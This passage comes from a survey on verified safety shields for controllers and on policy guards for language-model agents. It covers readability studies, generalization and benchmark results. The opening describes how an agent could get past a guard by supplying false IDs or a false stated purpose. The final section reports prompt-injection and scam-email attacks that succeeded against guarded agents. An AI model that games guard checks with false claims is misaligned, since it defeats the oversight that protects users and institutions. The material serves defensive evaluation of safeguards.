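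The agent itself can be a third way past a guard, when a rule relies on information the agent supplies. In Hong and colleagues' guard for airline tickets, the agent must give the user's ID as an extra argument to the tool for cancelling a ticket, and the guard checks that the ID matches the ticket's owner. Unless something else ties the ID to the person in the conversation, an agent that has looked up the owner could enter the owner's ID while acting for a stranger. The medical guards have a similar rule, which requires the stated purpose of a query to be "patient care". An agent collecting records for a research project could enter those words.

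NOMOS closes this gap by ignoring the agent's own claims, and it uses no language model at run time. However, people have to write a condition in advance for every kind of fact that a rule might need. They wrote 34 conditions for the three domains of τ²-bench, and a clause that needs any other condition gets no rule.

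## Whether people can read and review the result

Researchers often give readability as a reason to prefer a short program to a neural network, but reading a program involves several skills. One is *following* its steps from an input to an output, and another is *predicting* what it will do in a new case without running it. It is harder to notice that the *specification is wrong*, meaning that the program meets it exactly but people want something else.

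The online shop's faulty rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. A reader can easily follow this rule and predict that it will refuse an account lookup for a new user. To see that this makes every conversation fail, the reader also has to remember that the lookup is how users get authenticated.

### Three programs side by side

The shield that Zhu and colleagues found for the pendulum with the 23° limit begins with this test:

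17533η⁴ + 13732η³ω + 3831η²ω² − 5472ηω³ + 8579ω⁴ + 6813η³ + 9634η²ω + 3947ηω² − 120ω³ + 1928η² + 1915ηω + 1104ω² − 313 ≤ 0

If the test passes, the program returns about −17.28η − 10.09ω. Two more branches of the same form follow, and the whole program contains 45 numbers.

The program is just arithmetic, so anyone can follow it, but few people could predict its output by eye. Suppose η and ω are both 0.2 (in radians, so the rod leans by about 11.5°). The polynomial in the first branch is about +108, so that branch does not apply. The polynomial in the second is about −29, so that branch runs and returns about −5.6. To predict when the shield will override the network, a reader also needs the equations of motion, because the shield tests the state that the network's action would lead to.

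Mistakes in such a program are hard to see. When the rod is stationary and leans 23° to the left, the first polynomial is about +12, which correctly puts this state outside the safe region. If the coefficient 1928 were 1828, the value would be about −4, and the shield would accept states slightly past the limit. A solver would reject the altered polynomial, but a human reader would almost certainly miss the change. The published program does contain a visible mistake, as its second branch calls the inputs x and y instead of η and ω.

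The quadcopter shield from Shi and colleagues has only three numbers: the two weights in K = −0.48η − 1.29ω and the limit of 0.59 on how far the network's command may differ from K. When η and ω are both 0.2, K is −0.354, so the shield accepts any command from −0.944 to 0.236. A reader can work this out on paper but can't tell from the code why 0.59, which came from simulations, is a safe threshold.

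An access rule can be even simpler. One of the Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues generated for medical records forbids the agent from searching for patient data without specifying which patient.

| Program | What a reader must do to predict it | What the automatic checks establish | What a reader could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum shield | Simulate one step and evaluate up to three polynomials | The network and program together stay safe in the environment model | A wrong coefficient |
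| Quadcopter shield | Do two multiplications and a comparison | The linear formula is safe when it is always in control | A threshold that is too loose |
| Access rule | See whether the search names a patient | The rule can affect a decision and does not contradict the others | A legitimate search that the rule refuses |

The pendulum shield has the strongest guarantee but is the hardest to read, because its form suits the solver. A degree-2 invariant would have been easier to read, but the solver found none.

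The solver has checked the polynomials, so a reviewer could reasonably skip them and read only the proof's assumptions, such as the 23° limit and the equations of motion. That is much less to read, but safety then depends on how well people can judge a specification.

The access rule is easy to read on its own, but an agent has to satisfy many such rules at once. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, 29 rules each blocked at least one call. They describe Cedar as human-readable and expect security engineers to audit the rules, but their experiments measured how many runs the rules blocked, not how well an engineer could audit them.

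### How people misread temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The project began at a research talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Greenman and colleagues then tested three classes of university students who had studied the logic and 29 researchers who had encountered it.

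Students made mistakes in 23% of their answers in 2021 and 24% in 2022 when translating formulas into English, and the researchers made mistakes in 15%. Writing formulas from English was much harder. Students got 47% wrong in both years, and the researchers got 28% wrong.

A common mistake was to overlook that, in this logic, "x until y" is true only if y eventually happens. Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 made this mistake at least once. For an agent, the formula "send nothing until a manager approves" therefore also requires a manager to approve at some point, which the rule's writer probably did not intend.

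When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Without it, the formula "if the agent has read a confidential file, it does not send an email" applies only to the first moment of a run. The agent could read the file one step later and then send any email without violating the formula.

### Whether people notice a bad specification

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a task closer to a real safety review. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators above. Each one constrained how a blue team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw the starting positions and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey it.

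For example, a specification might require a blue player to reach the flag within 20 steps and get home within 40, but include no rule about a red player standing near the route. Many of the plans it permits would win, but the specification is invalid because it also permits plans that pass too close to the red player and lose.

Participants each answered 30 questions and averaged 45% correct, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications, so more often than not they were right about valid ones but wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous mistake for a safeguard, because it lets through a rule that permits harm.

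Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Those who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most experienced were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The 45% is not an estimate of how often professional reviewers succeed, because most participants were new to formal methods, all were new to the task, and a correct answer earned them only $0.67. But the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and a real robot would probably need longer ones. The result casts serious doubt on the common assumption that a logical specification is readable simply because each symbol has a clear meaning. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about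 temporal logic, and none had tested them on people.

### Tests with generated controllers

Some researchers who turn networks into simpler programs have also begun to test readers, mainly by asking them to predict what a program will do. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) showed 50 people a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants predicted which action the tree would choose in four situations, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a study with the same kind of task.

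A person can do this task without understanding the controller. In one of the paper's examples, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0, below 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and reaches action 7. The features are outputs of a neural network and have no names, so the reader learns nothing about ghosts or walls. Qian and colleagues list assigning meanings to the features as future work.

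Other recent work still judges readability by how the program looks. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes its rules for ordering jobs as human-readable but leaves studies with people for later. One rule compares zero with a weighted sum of five quantities that have abbreviated names. A scheduling expert might well understand it, but that would need to be tested.

### Measuring readability without people

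Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for a person's effort in predicting a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every program as plain step-by-step Python. Without this step, programs of very different sizes got nearly the same scores.

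The two measures, time and size, can rank programs differently. Decision trees beat small networks on time because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a small network can score better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues also found that networks with better scores took less time to verify, so programs that are easier to read are sometimes also easier to verify.

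Neither measure depends on whether a person can understand what the numbers mean. The pendulum shield would do well on both compared with the network it guards, which has nearly 50,000 weights, but its behavior would still be hard to predict from reading it.

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses a language model as the reader. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in everyday language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. A third rejects explanations that contain programming jargon, because otherwise the explanation could restate the code. The score measures how closely the best of five rebuilt programs matches the original's behaviour.

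For 20 generated programs that play a strategy game, versions rebuilt from their explanations chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time. Bashir and colleagues then added lines that did not affect the programs' behaviour. Agreement fell to 86.6% with 10 extra lines and 73.2% with 23. A different program picked at random from the same set agreed with the original 73.3% of the time, so by this measure the explanations of the most cluttered programs were almost useless.

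The score therefore responds to clutter, as a measure of readability should. But Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about the subject than the intended readers, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. The gap between models and readers has probably grown since 2023, because a current model might cope with clutter that would confuse a person. The score also cannot reveal a bad specification. A model could explain the shop's authentication rule perfectly and rebuild it exactly, even though the rule would block every conversation.

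### Showing reviewers concrete cases

Reviewers can look at concrete cases as well as the code. Several tools for checking guards already produce such cases. Google's verifier, for example, found a request on port 443 that a rewritten rule would wrongly allow. For the medical access rule, a program could list searches that the rule would refuse. If the list included "all patients on this ward who are due insulin at noon", a nurse might object immediately, without reading any Cedar.

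*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea, in which reviewers construct the cases themselves. In the study, 55 people did a simplified version of the capture-the-flag task, where the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". A control group just read the specifications. The other participants had to draw plans before answering, either three permitted plans that won to support "valid" or one permitted plan that lost to support "invalid". For some of them, a program checked that each plan obeyed the specification.

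| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing plans, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing plans roughly doubled the time. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study.

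The plans people drew help explain the result. Among people who reviewed a flawed specification, those who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than those who correctly rejected it. People who had drawn three permitted plans that win may have felt reassured, but those plans are no evidence against a fourth that loses. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught.

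A solver can carry out that search systematically. Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers edge cases automatically. They note that signal temporal logic makes this practical because it can score how narrowly a plan satisfies a specification. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between two specifications, which might counter the tendency to approve whatever they are shown. A solver could support this by finding a case where the two give different results. Neither experiment tested these proposals.

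Some indirect evidence supports them. Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. Among the 2021 students, 64 of 513 answers (12%) showed an identifiable misconception, compared with error rates of 23% for reading formulas and 47% for writing them. People may therefore be better at judging a specific case than a general rule. The comparison is rough, since a yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly.

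The remaining difficulty is choosing which cases to show reviewers. In the capture-the-flag game, a program can define winning exactly, so a solver could find the losing plan without a reviewer. But a hospital has no formula for which searches its nurses need, so the solver would have to choose cases another way, such as those a rule only just refuses or those on which two drafts disagree. These might not include the case that would make a nurse object.

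## How shields for controllers fare on states and conditions they were not built for

A deployed shield can receive four kinds of input that were not used to build it. Of these, a safety proof covers only new states inside the model.

| Unseen input | Example for the pendulum | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new state inside the model | A lean of 7.3° at 2.1° per second, which no simulation happened to visit | Yes |
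| A disturbance beyond the assumed bound | A harder push than the proof allows for | No |
| Changed dynamics | A heavier rod | No |
| A new task | A limit of 30° where the old limit was 90° | No |

The shields cover all new states, and for those of Zhu and colleagues, this coverage does not depend on the network. But Aegis would need new simulations for a new network, because Shi and colleagues chose its threshold by simulating a particular one.

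Zhu and colleagues' published programs end with a branch that aborts if no invariant contains the current state. In the model, a system that starts in a permitted state never reaches that branch, but a real system might reach it, for instance if someone released the pendulum with the 23° limit at 40°.

### How much a clean test record establishes

Testing gives a weaker guarantee, even for new states inside the model. Suppose every simulated run has the same chance p of a violation. Then 1,000 independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

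p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the chance of a violation per run, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of runs without a violation. A thousand such runs give a bound of about 0.3%. Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and report an average of zero violations with a shield, so every repetition must have had none. That makes 10,000 runs without a violation for each system and lowers the bound to about 0.03%.

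A 0.3% bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a run lasts 50 seconds, and a machine in constant use operates for 1,728 such periods a day. If each period were like a fresh run, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about five failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, or nearly five years of simulated time.

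The bound also assumes that the equations of motion stay the same. Like a proof, a test record with no failures in one environment therefore does not cover a heavier rod or a new obstacle, unless the testers included those too.

### When an assumption fails

A disturbance larger than the assumed bound removes the guarantee but does not always cause harm. In the earlier example of a program that halves a position x at every step, x stays between −1 and 1 as long as no gust adds more than 0.5. A gust of 0.7 is harmless if x is 0.2, because the next position is 0.8. If x is 0.9, the next position is 1.15, which is unsafe. The shield cannot prevent this, because it chose the action before the gust arrived.

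The shield in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes the noise level assumed in the proof and the real noise level as separate inputs. At each step, it computes a box that contains every state the network's action might lead to, and it intervenes only if the box extends outside both the verified region and the set of permitted starting states. The proof for the backup controllers covers only the assumed noise, so even a correct intervention may fail if the real noise is greater.

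Changed dynamics can do more damage because the error affects every step. The train needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so its shield lets it get that close to the end of the track before braking. If wet rails weaken its braking by a fifth, it needs 250 metres. The shield still orders full braking at 200 metres, as the proof requires, and the train passes the end of the track at about 9 metres per second.

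A designer who expects wet rails can build the shield for weaker braking from the start. The proof then covers both wet and dry rails, but the train has to leave 250 metres even on dry ones. In general, a proof can cover more conditions if the shield allows fewer actions.

### Building a new shield for a changed system

Zhu and colleagues ran neural networks under conditions different from those they were trained in. They built a new shield for each change, so their results show how easily a shield can be replaced. They report no test of an old shield under new conditions.

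One experiment tightened the pendulum's angle limit from 90° to 30° and its angular velocity limit from 90° to 30° per second, as a self-balancing scooter might require. The old invariant contained states that the new limits forbid, so the old shield was no longer valid. Without a shield, the network entered the unsafe region 41 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield built for the tighter limits prevented all 41 violations and intervened in only 414 of five million decisions.

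The other experiments used larger networks, which Zhu and colleagues had trained to be nearly optimal under the original conditions. The new shields again prevented the violations.

| Change | Unsafe runs in 1,000 without a shield | Interventions | Time to build the new shield | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s | 2.91% |
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s | 8.11% |
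| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s | 6.53% |
| Self-driving car with a new obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s | 8.42% |

Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a new shield was much faster than training a new network. Building a shield is not always faster, since the one for the pendulum with the 23° limit took slightly longer than training its network.

Keeping the old network can also mean overriding it many times. The shield for the car with the obstacle overrode about 2% of all decisions, or more than 500 for each run that would have been unsafe. The network had learned to drive without the obstacle, so it probably kept steering towards it. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well the shielded systems performed their tasks after these changes, so the same figures could come from a car that stayed safe by never getting past the obstacle.

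Rebuilding a shield also depends on someone noticing the change and knowing the new equations. Zhu and colleagues knew that the pendulum was 0.3 kg heavier. If a real machine gains weight unnoticed, it keeps the shield designed for its original weight.

### Whether programs carry over better than networks

Several studies report that short programs tend to keep working under new conditions, and do so more often than networks, which would make rebuilding matter less. But these studies are only indirect evidence about shields because they test programs that do all the controlling themselves, and a program that drives well on a new track still has no proof of safety there.

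In the PROPEL experiments, Verma and colleagues trained controllers on each of five simulated race tracks and tested them on the other four. At least half of the programs completed a lap in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, while at least half of the networks did so in only 2. However, most of the networks trained on the two hardest tracks could not complete even the track they were trained on, so 8 of the 20 combinations are not a fair test of how well a competent network generalizes to other tracks. In the remaining 12, at least half of the programs completed a lap in 5, and at least half of the networks did in 2. Neither the programs nor the networks reached this standard on the longest track after training on a different one, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge much room for improvement.

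The programs were also slower. On one new track where both succeeded, the programs' median lap took 201 seconds and the networks' took 91.

A stronger reason to expect programs to carry over to new conditions is that some tasks repeat the same steps. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, give the example of a car leaving a tight parking space. Their program is a *state machine*, with several modes and rules for switching between them. It makes the car drive forward and to the left until it is close to the car in front, then backward and to the right until it is close to the car behind, and repeats this until the car can get out. A tighter space needs more repetitions but no change to the program.

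Inala and colleagues tested such programs on six tasks under conditions outside the training range, such as a longer obstacle course or a pendulum with a different mass. A run counted as a success if the system stayed safe and reached its goal. Four of the six programs succeeded in all 1,000 test runs. The other two controlled quadcopters, which sometimes collided with obstacles near the end of the longer course. The networks mostly did well in training, but only those for the pendulum and a simulated swimmer also did well in the tests. These two still took longer than the programs to reach their goals.

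### The case that the comparisons were unfair

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four papers that had reported an advantage for programs over neural networks, including those by Verma and colleagues and by Inala and colleagues. Rajabpour's team suspected that the networks had failed because of how they were trained.

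For the race tracks, their explanation was speed. A network learns to drive as fast as its training track allows and then crashes on a sharper bend, while a program that drives more slowly gets round. They tested this by changing the reward, which at each moment is

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. With β = 1, as in the original experiments, speeding up increases the reward for a car pointing straight ahead whenever |d| is below 1. With β = 0.5, this is true only when |d| is below 0.5, so slowing down increases the reward when the car is farther off centre.

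With the original reward, all three networks trained on each track crashed on both new tracks. With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, and of those, 76% also completed one new track and 69% the other. Only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap of the harder training track, but all four also completed both new tracks. Four successes are limited evidence, because four networks that each had only a 47% chance of success would all succeed about 5% of the time. Still, the result is a clear change from crashing every time, and it came from changing only the reward.

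In a second group of tasks, a robot learns on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares and then works on one of 100 by 100. In the original experiments, the programs received only the squares next to the robot as input. One kind of network received the entire grid, and another received the same limited input as the programs but had a more complicated design with a memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the limited input plus its own last action. The last action matters because the squares next to the robot can be the same whether it is going upstairs or downstairs.

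| Average score on the large grid (1 is best) | Programs | Network that sees the entire grid | Simple network with a limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escaping a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Visiting four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the programs on every task. Restricting the inputs helped because a network given every input can rely on details that predict the right action only on small grids. In the maze, a robot that senses only its surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

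The results for parking were less clear. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks, and tested each from 100 starting positions in tighter spaces than those used in training. The average success rate fell from 26% to 16% for the state machines and from 86% to 18% for the networks. Only two controllers succeeded from all 100 positions, and both were state machines.

These state machines did much worse than the one reported by Inala and colleagues, who trained each controller five times and kept the one that did best in training. That may explain part of the difference. But if only 2 in 30 attempts succeed, five attempts would produce a success only about three times in ten, so luck or differences in the set-up may also have contributed.

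Rajabpour and colleagues leave open whether programs have an advantage, and suggest testing them on problems that need a data structure networks struggle to learn, such as a queue. In their example, a robot has to find the shortest path through a maze with few walls. A language model wrote a program that used breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places to explore. The program worked on mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 squares, while a network with a memory scored about 0.1 out of 1 on both. This comparison is also unequal, because breadth-first search assumes that the robot can jump between distant squares, as Rajabpour and colleagues note, and because the language model had very likely seen the algorithm in training.

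Being short does not by itself make a program robust. The race-track programs may have generalized because they drove slowly, and the grid programs because they had few inputs. A designer can also make a network drive slowly or limit its inputs, but a network that generalizes well still lacks the proof that a shield provides.

### Shields that allow for an uncertain model

A shield can also account for uncertainty about the system's dynamics. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses data from the system to estimate a range for each probability instead of a single value. For example, a robot might slip on a floor between 5% and 15% of the time, and the shield has to keep it safe for every value in that range. Under mild assumptions, this shield allows exactly those ways of acting that are safe under every model consistent with these ranges. As more data narrows the ranges,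 the shield becomes more permissive.

The guarantee holds with high confidence for the system that produced the data. If the floor later becomes wet, the old data may give a narrow range around the wrong value, and the shield would then be permissive on the basis of a wrong estimate.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a shield that learns its model during training with one that has the true model from the start. In most test environments, the two had about the same number of safety violations. The first update of the learned model usually changed the shield the most. These results are encouraging for systems whose dynamics are unknown but fixed.

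Feng and colleagues build shields with unknown quantities that the system measures as it runs. They point out that a single bounded disturbance cannot express every kind of uncertainty, and their method also allows unknown functions, such as one describing how a railway's slope changes along its length. An expert can add any constraint the function is known to satisfy, and the proof then covers every function that meets the constraint, but not those that break it.

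Kwon and colleagues tested a shield on dynamics outside its training range. In training, they varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7. For the test, they drew values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The shield estimates the current dynamics from recent movements, predicts where each candidate action would lead, and adds a safety margin that grows when its recent predictions have been poor. Combined with training that discouraged risky actions, it gave a better balance between reward and safety than six other learning methods, even though those methods were given the true values of the varied parameters.

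The shield reduced violations but did not rule them out. If no candidate action passes the check, the shield still carries out the one with the best safety score. Kwon and colleagues set the permitted rate of prediction failures to 2%. Their theorem then limits unsafe steps to 2% in the long run, if a safe action is always available and the safety margins remain accurate as conditions change. They warn of "false confidence" if people trust the shield outside these assumptions, and recommend using it as one of several layers of protection. They tested the shield only in simulation.

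### Tests on physical robots

Zhu and colleagues also tested their synthesised shields only in simulation, as did Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues found tiny errors in their linear models, but they did so by comparing two sets of equations, so the errors don't show how well either set matches a physical machine.

The hardware evidence comes from related safety filters, which also use a model to correct a controller's commands but are not synthesised programs. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid robot performs a karate chop with a filter meant to keep it within set limits. A filter based on the robot's dynamics kept it safe in simulation while interfering less than the alternatives, but on the real robot the same filter let it break the limits slightly, mainly during fast movements.

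The paper names delays, sensor noise and model errors, such as missing friction, as the main differences between the simulation and the robot. Delay helps explain why fast movements were worse. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so a correction that arrives that late needs at least 4 centimetres of margin.

Model errors can be large even for something as easy to measure as weight. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes experiments with a humanoid that weighed 102 kg on a scale but 96 kg in the model used to control it. A proof for a robot of exactly 96 kg would not apply to this one.

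*LEAP-CBF* (2026) tests safety filters when another machine behaves unexpectedly. A four-legged robot had to walk past four points while avoiding a small drone. In the model, the drone flew straight at a constant speed, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random moments. In one comparison, the drone turned into the robot's path, and a filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method, failed to prevent a collision. The paper's own filter, which is designed to allow for hostile disturbances, avoided the collision. It also had the best safety record of the filters tested, and its robot finished closest to the last point. Designers can therefore prepare for some departures from the model without predicting them exactly.

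A filter can also create unfamiliar conditions for the network it protects. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) explains how this can make a humanoid lose its balance. The network was trained without a filter, so each correction puts the robot in a position that the network may not handle well. The robot's feet may then touch or leave the ground at unexpected moments, which makes it harder for the filter to determine which model of the robot applies. The robot could also fall without breaking a rule that keeps its torso clear of obstacles, because that rule does not require it to stay upright. The paper's remedy is to train the network further with the filter on, and to give it a record of recent corrections so that it can learn to compensate for them.

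## How guard code for language-model agents fares on cases it was not built from

Few guards for language-model agents have an environment model detailed enough to support the kind of proof that shields have, so the evidence on how they handle new cases comes mostly from benchmarks. A new case may be another round of the same game, another customer under the same policy, another attack, an unfamiliar tool or a different agent model. A guard that handles one kind of new case may fail on another.

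A guard can fail by allowing a harmful action or blocking a legitimate one, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the guard works well unless the study also measures how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

### New rounds of the same game

Lou and colleagues tested each move checker on new rounds of the one game it served, which is the easiest kind of new case. Each test consisted of ten runs of 1,000 steps, and every move was legal in all 145 games.

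Ten runs without an illegal move are weak evidence that a checker is reliable for any one game. By the same calculation as for shields, they show with 95% confidence only that the chance of an illegal move in a run is below about 26%. A checker that failed in one run out of five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. The evidence about the average game is much stronger, because 1,450 runs without an illegal move put the average failure rate below about 0.2% at the same confidence level.

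These tests did not count how often a checker wrongly refused a legal move. With its checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%, and its average reward in single-player games rose from 0.673 to 0.745. Checkers that refused many good moves would probably have prevented these results, but a checker that refused only a rare legal move could go unnoticed.

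Programs that chose every move themselves did better still, averaging 0.870 on the single-player games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

### New conversations under a written policy

Yu and colleagues compiled the NOMOS rules from written policies, then ran an agent through 250 simulated conversations with airline customers and 456 with customers of an online shop. They judged the results by a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because using the guard's own rules would have been circular.

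| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Shop, no guard | Shop, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Of these, policy violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the guard, which refused 226 attempted changes. In the shop, the number of changes hardly fell, so the drop in violations there can't come from the agent doing less. The guard made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks either agent completed on a single attempt. With the guard, the airline agent was significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

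The violation rates depend on how strictly one reads the policy's confirmation requirement. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the guard reduces violations from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop. On that reading, the shop's gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

An audit found that the hand-written rules also missed some refunds sent to the wrong place and exchanges of an item for an identical one. When Yu and colleagues added two rules for these cases, the shop's measured violation rate with the guard rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the guard had no rules for them either. Violations of a clause missing from both the hand-written rules and the guard would not appear in the results.

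The airline rules also reduced violations with a second agent model, Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the policy more often than the first when unguarded. Violations fell from 86.9% of changes to 7.1%, and completed tasks rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But with the guard, this agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change. If the guard had refused every change, the agent would probably still have completed at least 36% of the tasks, compared with 22.8% without a guard. Much of the gain in completed tasks may therefore be due to the benchmark, where the right answer is often to change nothing.

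Zwerdling and colleagues also scored their guard code on 61 hand-written tests that were not used to build it. According to Yu and colleagues, neither those tests nor the agent set-up used for the reported airline results is public, so others can't repeat the evaluation.

Later papers disagree about what these guards can check. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the guards have no access to the conversation, so they can't check whether a user has confirmed a change. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), they can use the conversation but act only once the agent proposes a call. The disagreement matters because the confirmation rule accounted for 61% of NOMOS's refusals for the airline and 84% for the shop.

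### A guard that blocks nearly every change

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent and counted the runs in which their Cedar rules would have blocked at least one call. The recordings cover ordinary tasks and adversarial tasks designed to make the agent break the policy. They come from three versions of the agent: one that sent raw web requests, one with a separate tool for each kind of request, and one that also had Hong and colleagues' hand-written guard.

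Cedar can stop only tool calls, and in many runs the agent just looked something up, so the most informative figures are for runs in which it tried to change a record.

| Version of the agent | Ordinary runs blocked | Adversarial runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Separate tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Separate tools and hand-written guard | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

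In total, the rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs and 253 of the 259 ordinary ones. A guard that refused every change would have blocked only six more ordinary runs.

These figures measure *coverage*, how often the rules apply, rather than *precision*, the share of refusals that are correct. Measuring precision would require someone to decide, for each blocked call, whether the policy forbade it. Mondl and colleagues state that they evaluate coverage and not usefulness, but readers could easily mistake a high block rate for evidence of accuracy.

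Many of the refusals may have been correct. The two rules that applied most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before a change. An agent that skips these steps breaks the policy. A live agent could respond to the refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again, but a recording can't show whether the change would then go through.

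Other rules look too narrow for a hospital. A language model translated some of them into Cedar from Hong and colleagues' code for the benchmark's tools, rather than from the policy. One of these applied 280 times, and its name suggests that it accepts only service requests marked "stat" (urgent). If so, it would refuse every routine request.

### Attacks in tasks the search never used

Li and colleagues built and tested each guard on different tasks. They ran a separate search for each combination of five agent models and three domains. Each search could use 60 tasks, and the final test used another 100: 30 ordinary requests, 35 direct attacks and 35 indirect attacks. The table shows averages over the five models, without and with the guard.

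| Domain | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 65.7% → 24.6% | 49.1% → 8.0% | 85.3% → 76.0% |
| Finance | 36.6% → 9.7% | 37.1% → 13.7% | 83.2% → 84.6% |
| Telecom | 50.3% → 3.4% | 34.9% → 0.6% | 80.7% → 78.6% |
| All three | 50.9% → 12.6% | 40.4% → 7.4% | 83.1% → 79.8% |

The fall in attack success was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, the agent model already resisted nearly every attack. Across all 15, the guards stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without them, while 11 attacks succeeded only with a guard in place.

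With guards, the completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points, but by more than nine for the file-system agents. These are net figures, so there may have been more wrong refusals than they show if the new instructions also helped agents finish other tasks. In finance, for example, the agent model Kimi K2.5 completed 60.0% of ordinary tasks without a guard and 83.3% with one. For comparison, Li and colleagues tested Progent, which writes narrow permissions for each request. It held attacks to similar levels (14.7% direct and 6.3% indirect), but agents completed only 56.4% of ordinary tasks.

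Attempts to use the agent to scam a client succeeded in 9 of 15 cases, with or without a guard. Emailing clients is part of the agent's normal work, and the search found no check that could distinguish the scams from legitimate messages. Among individual models, the weakest result was with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the file system, where 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded.

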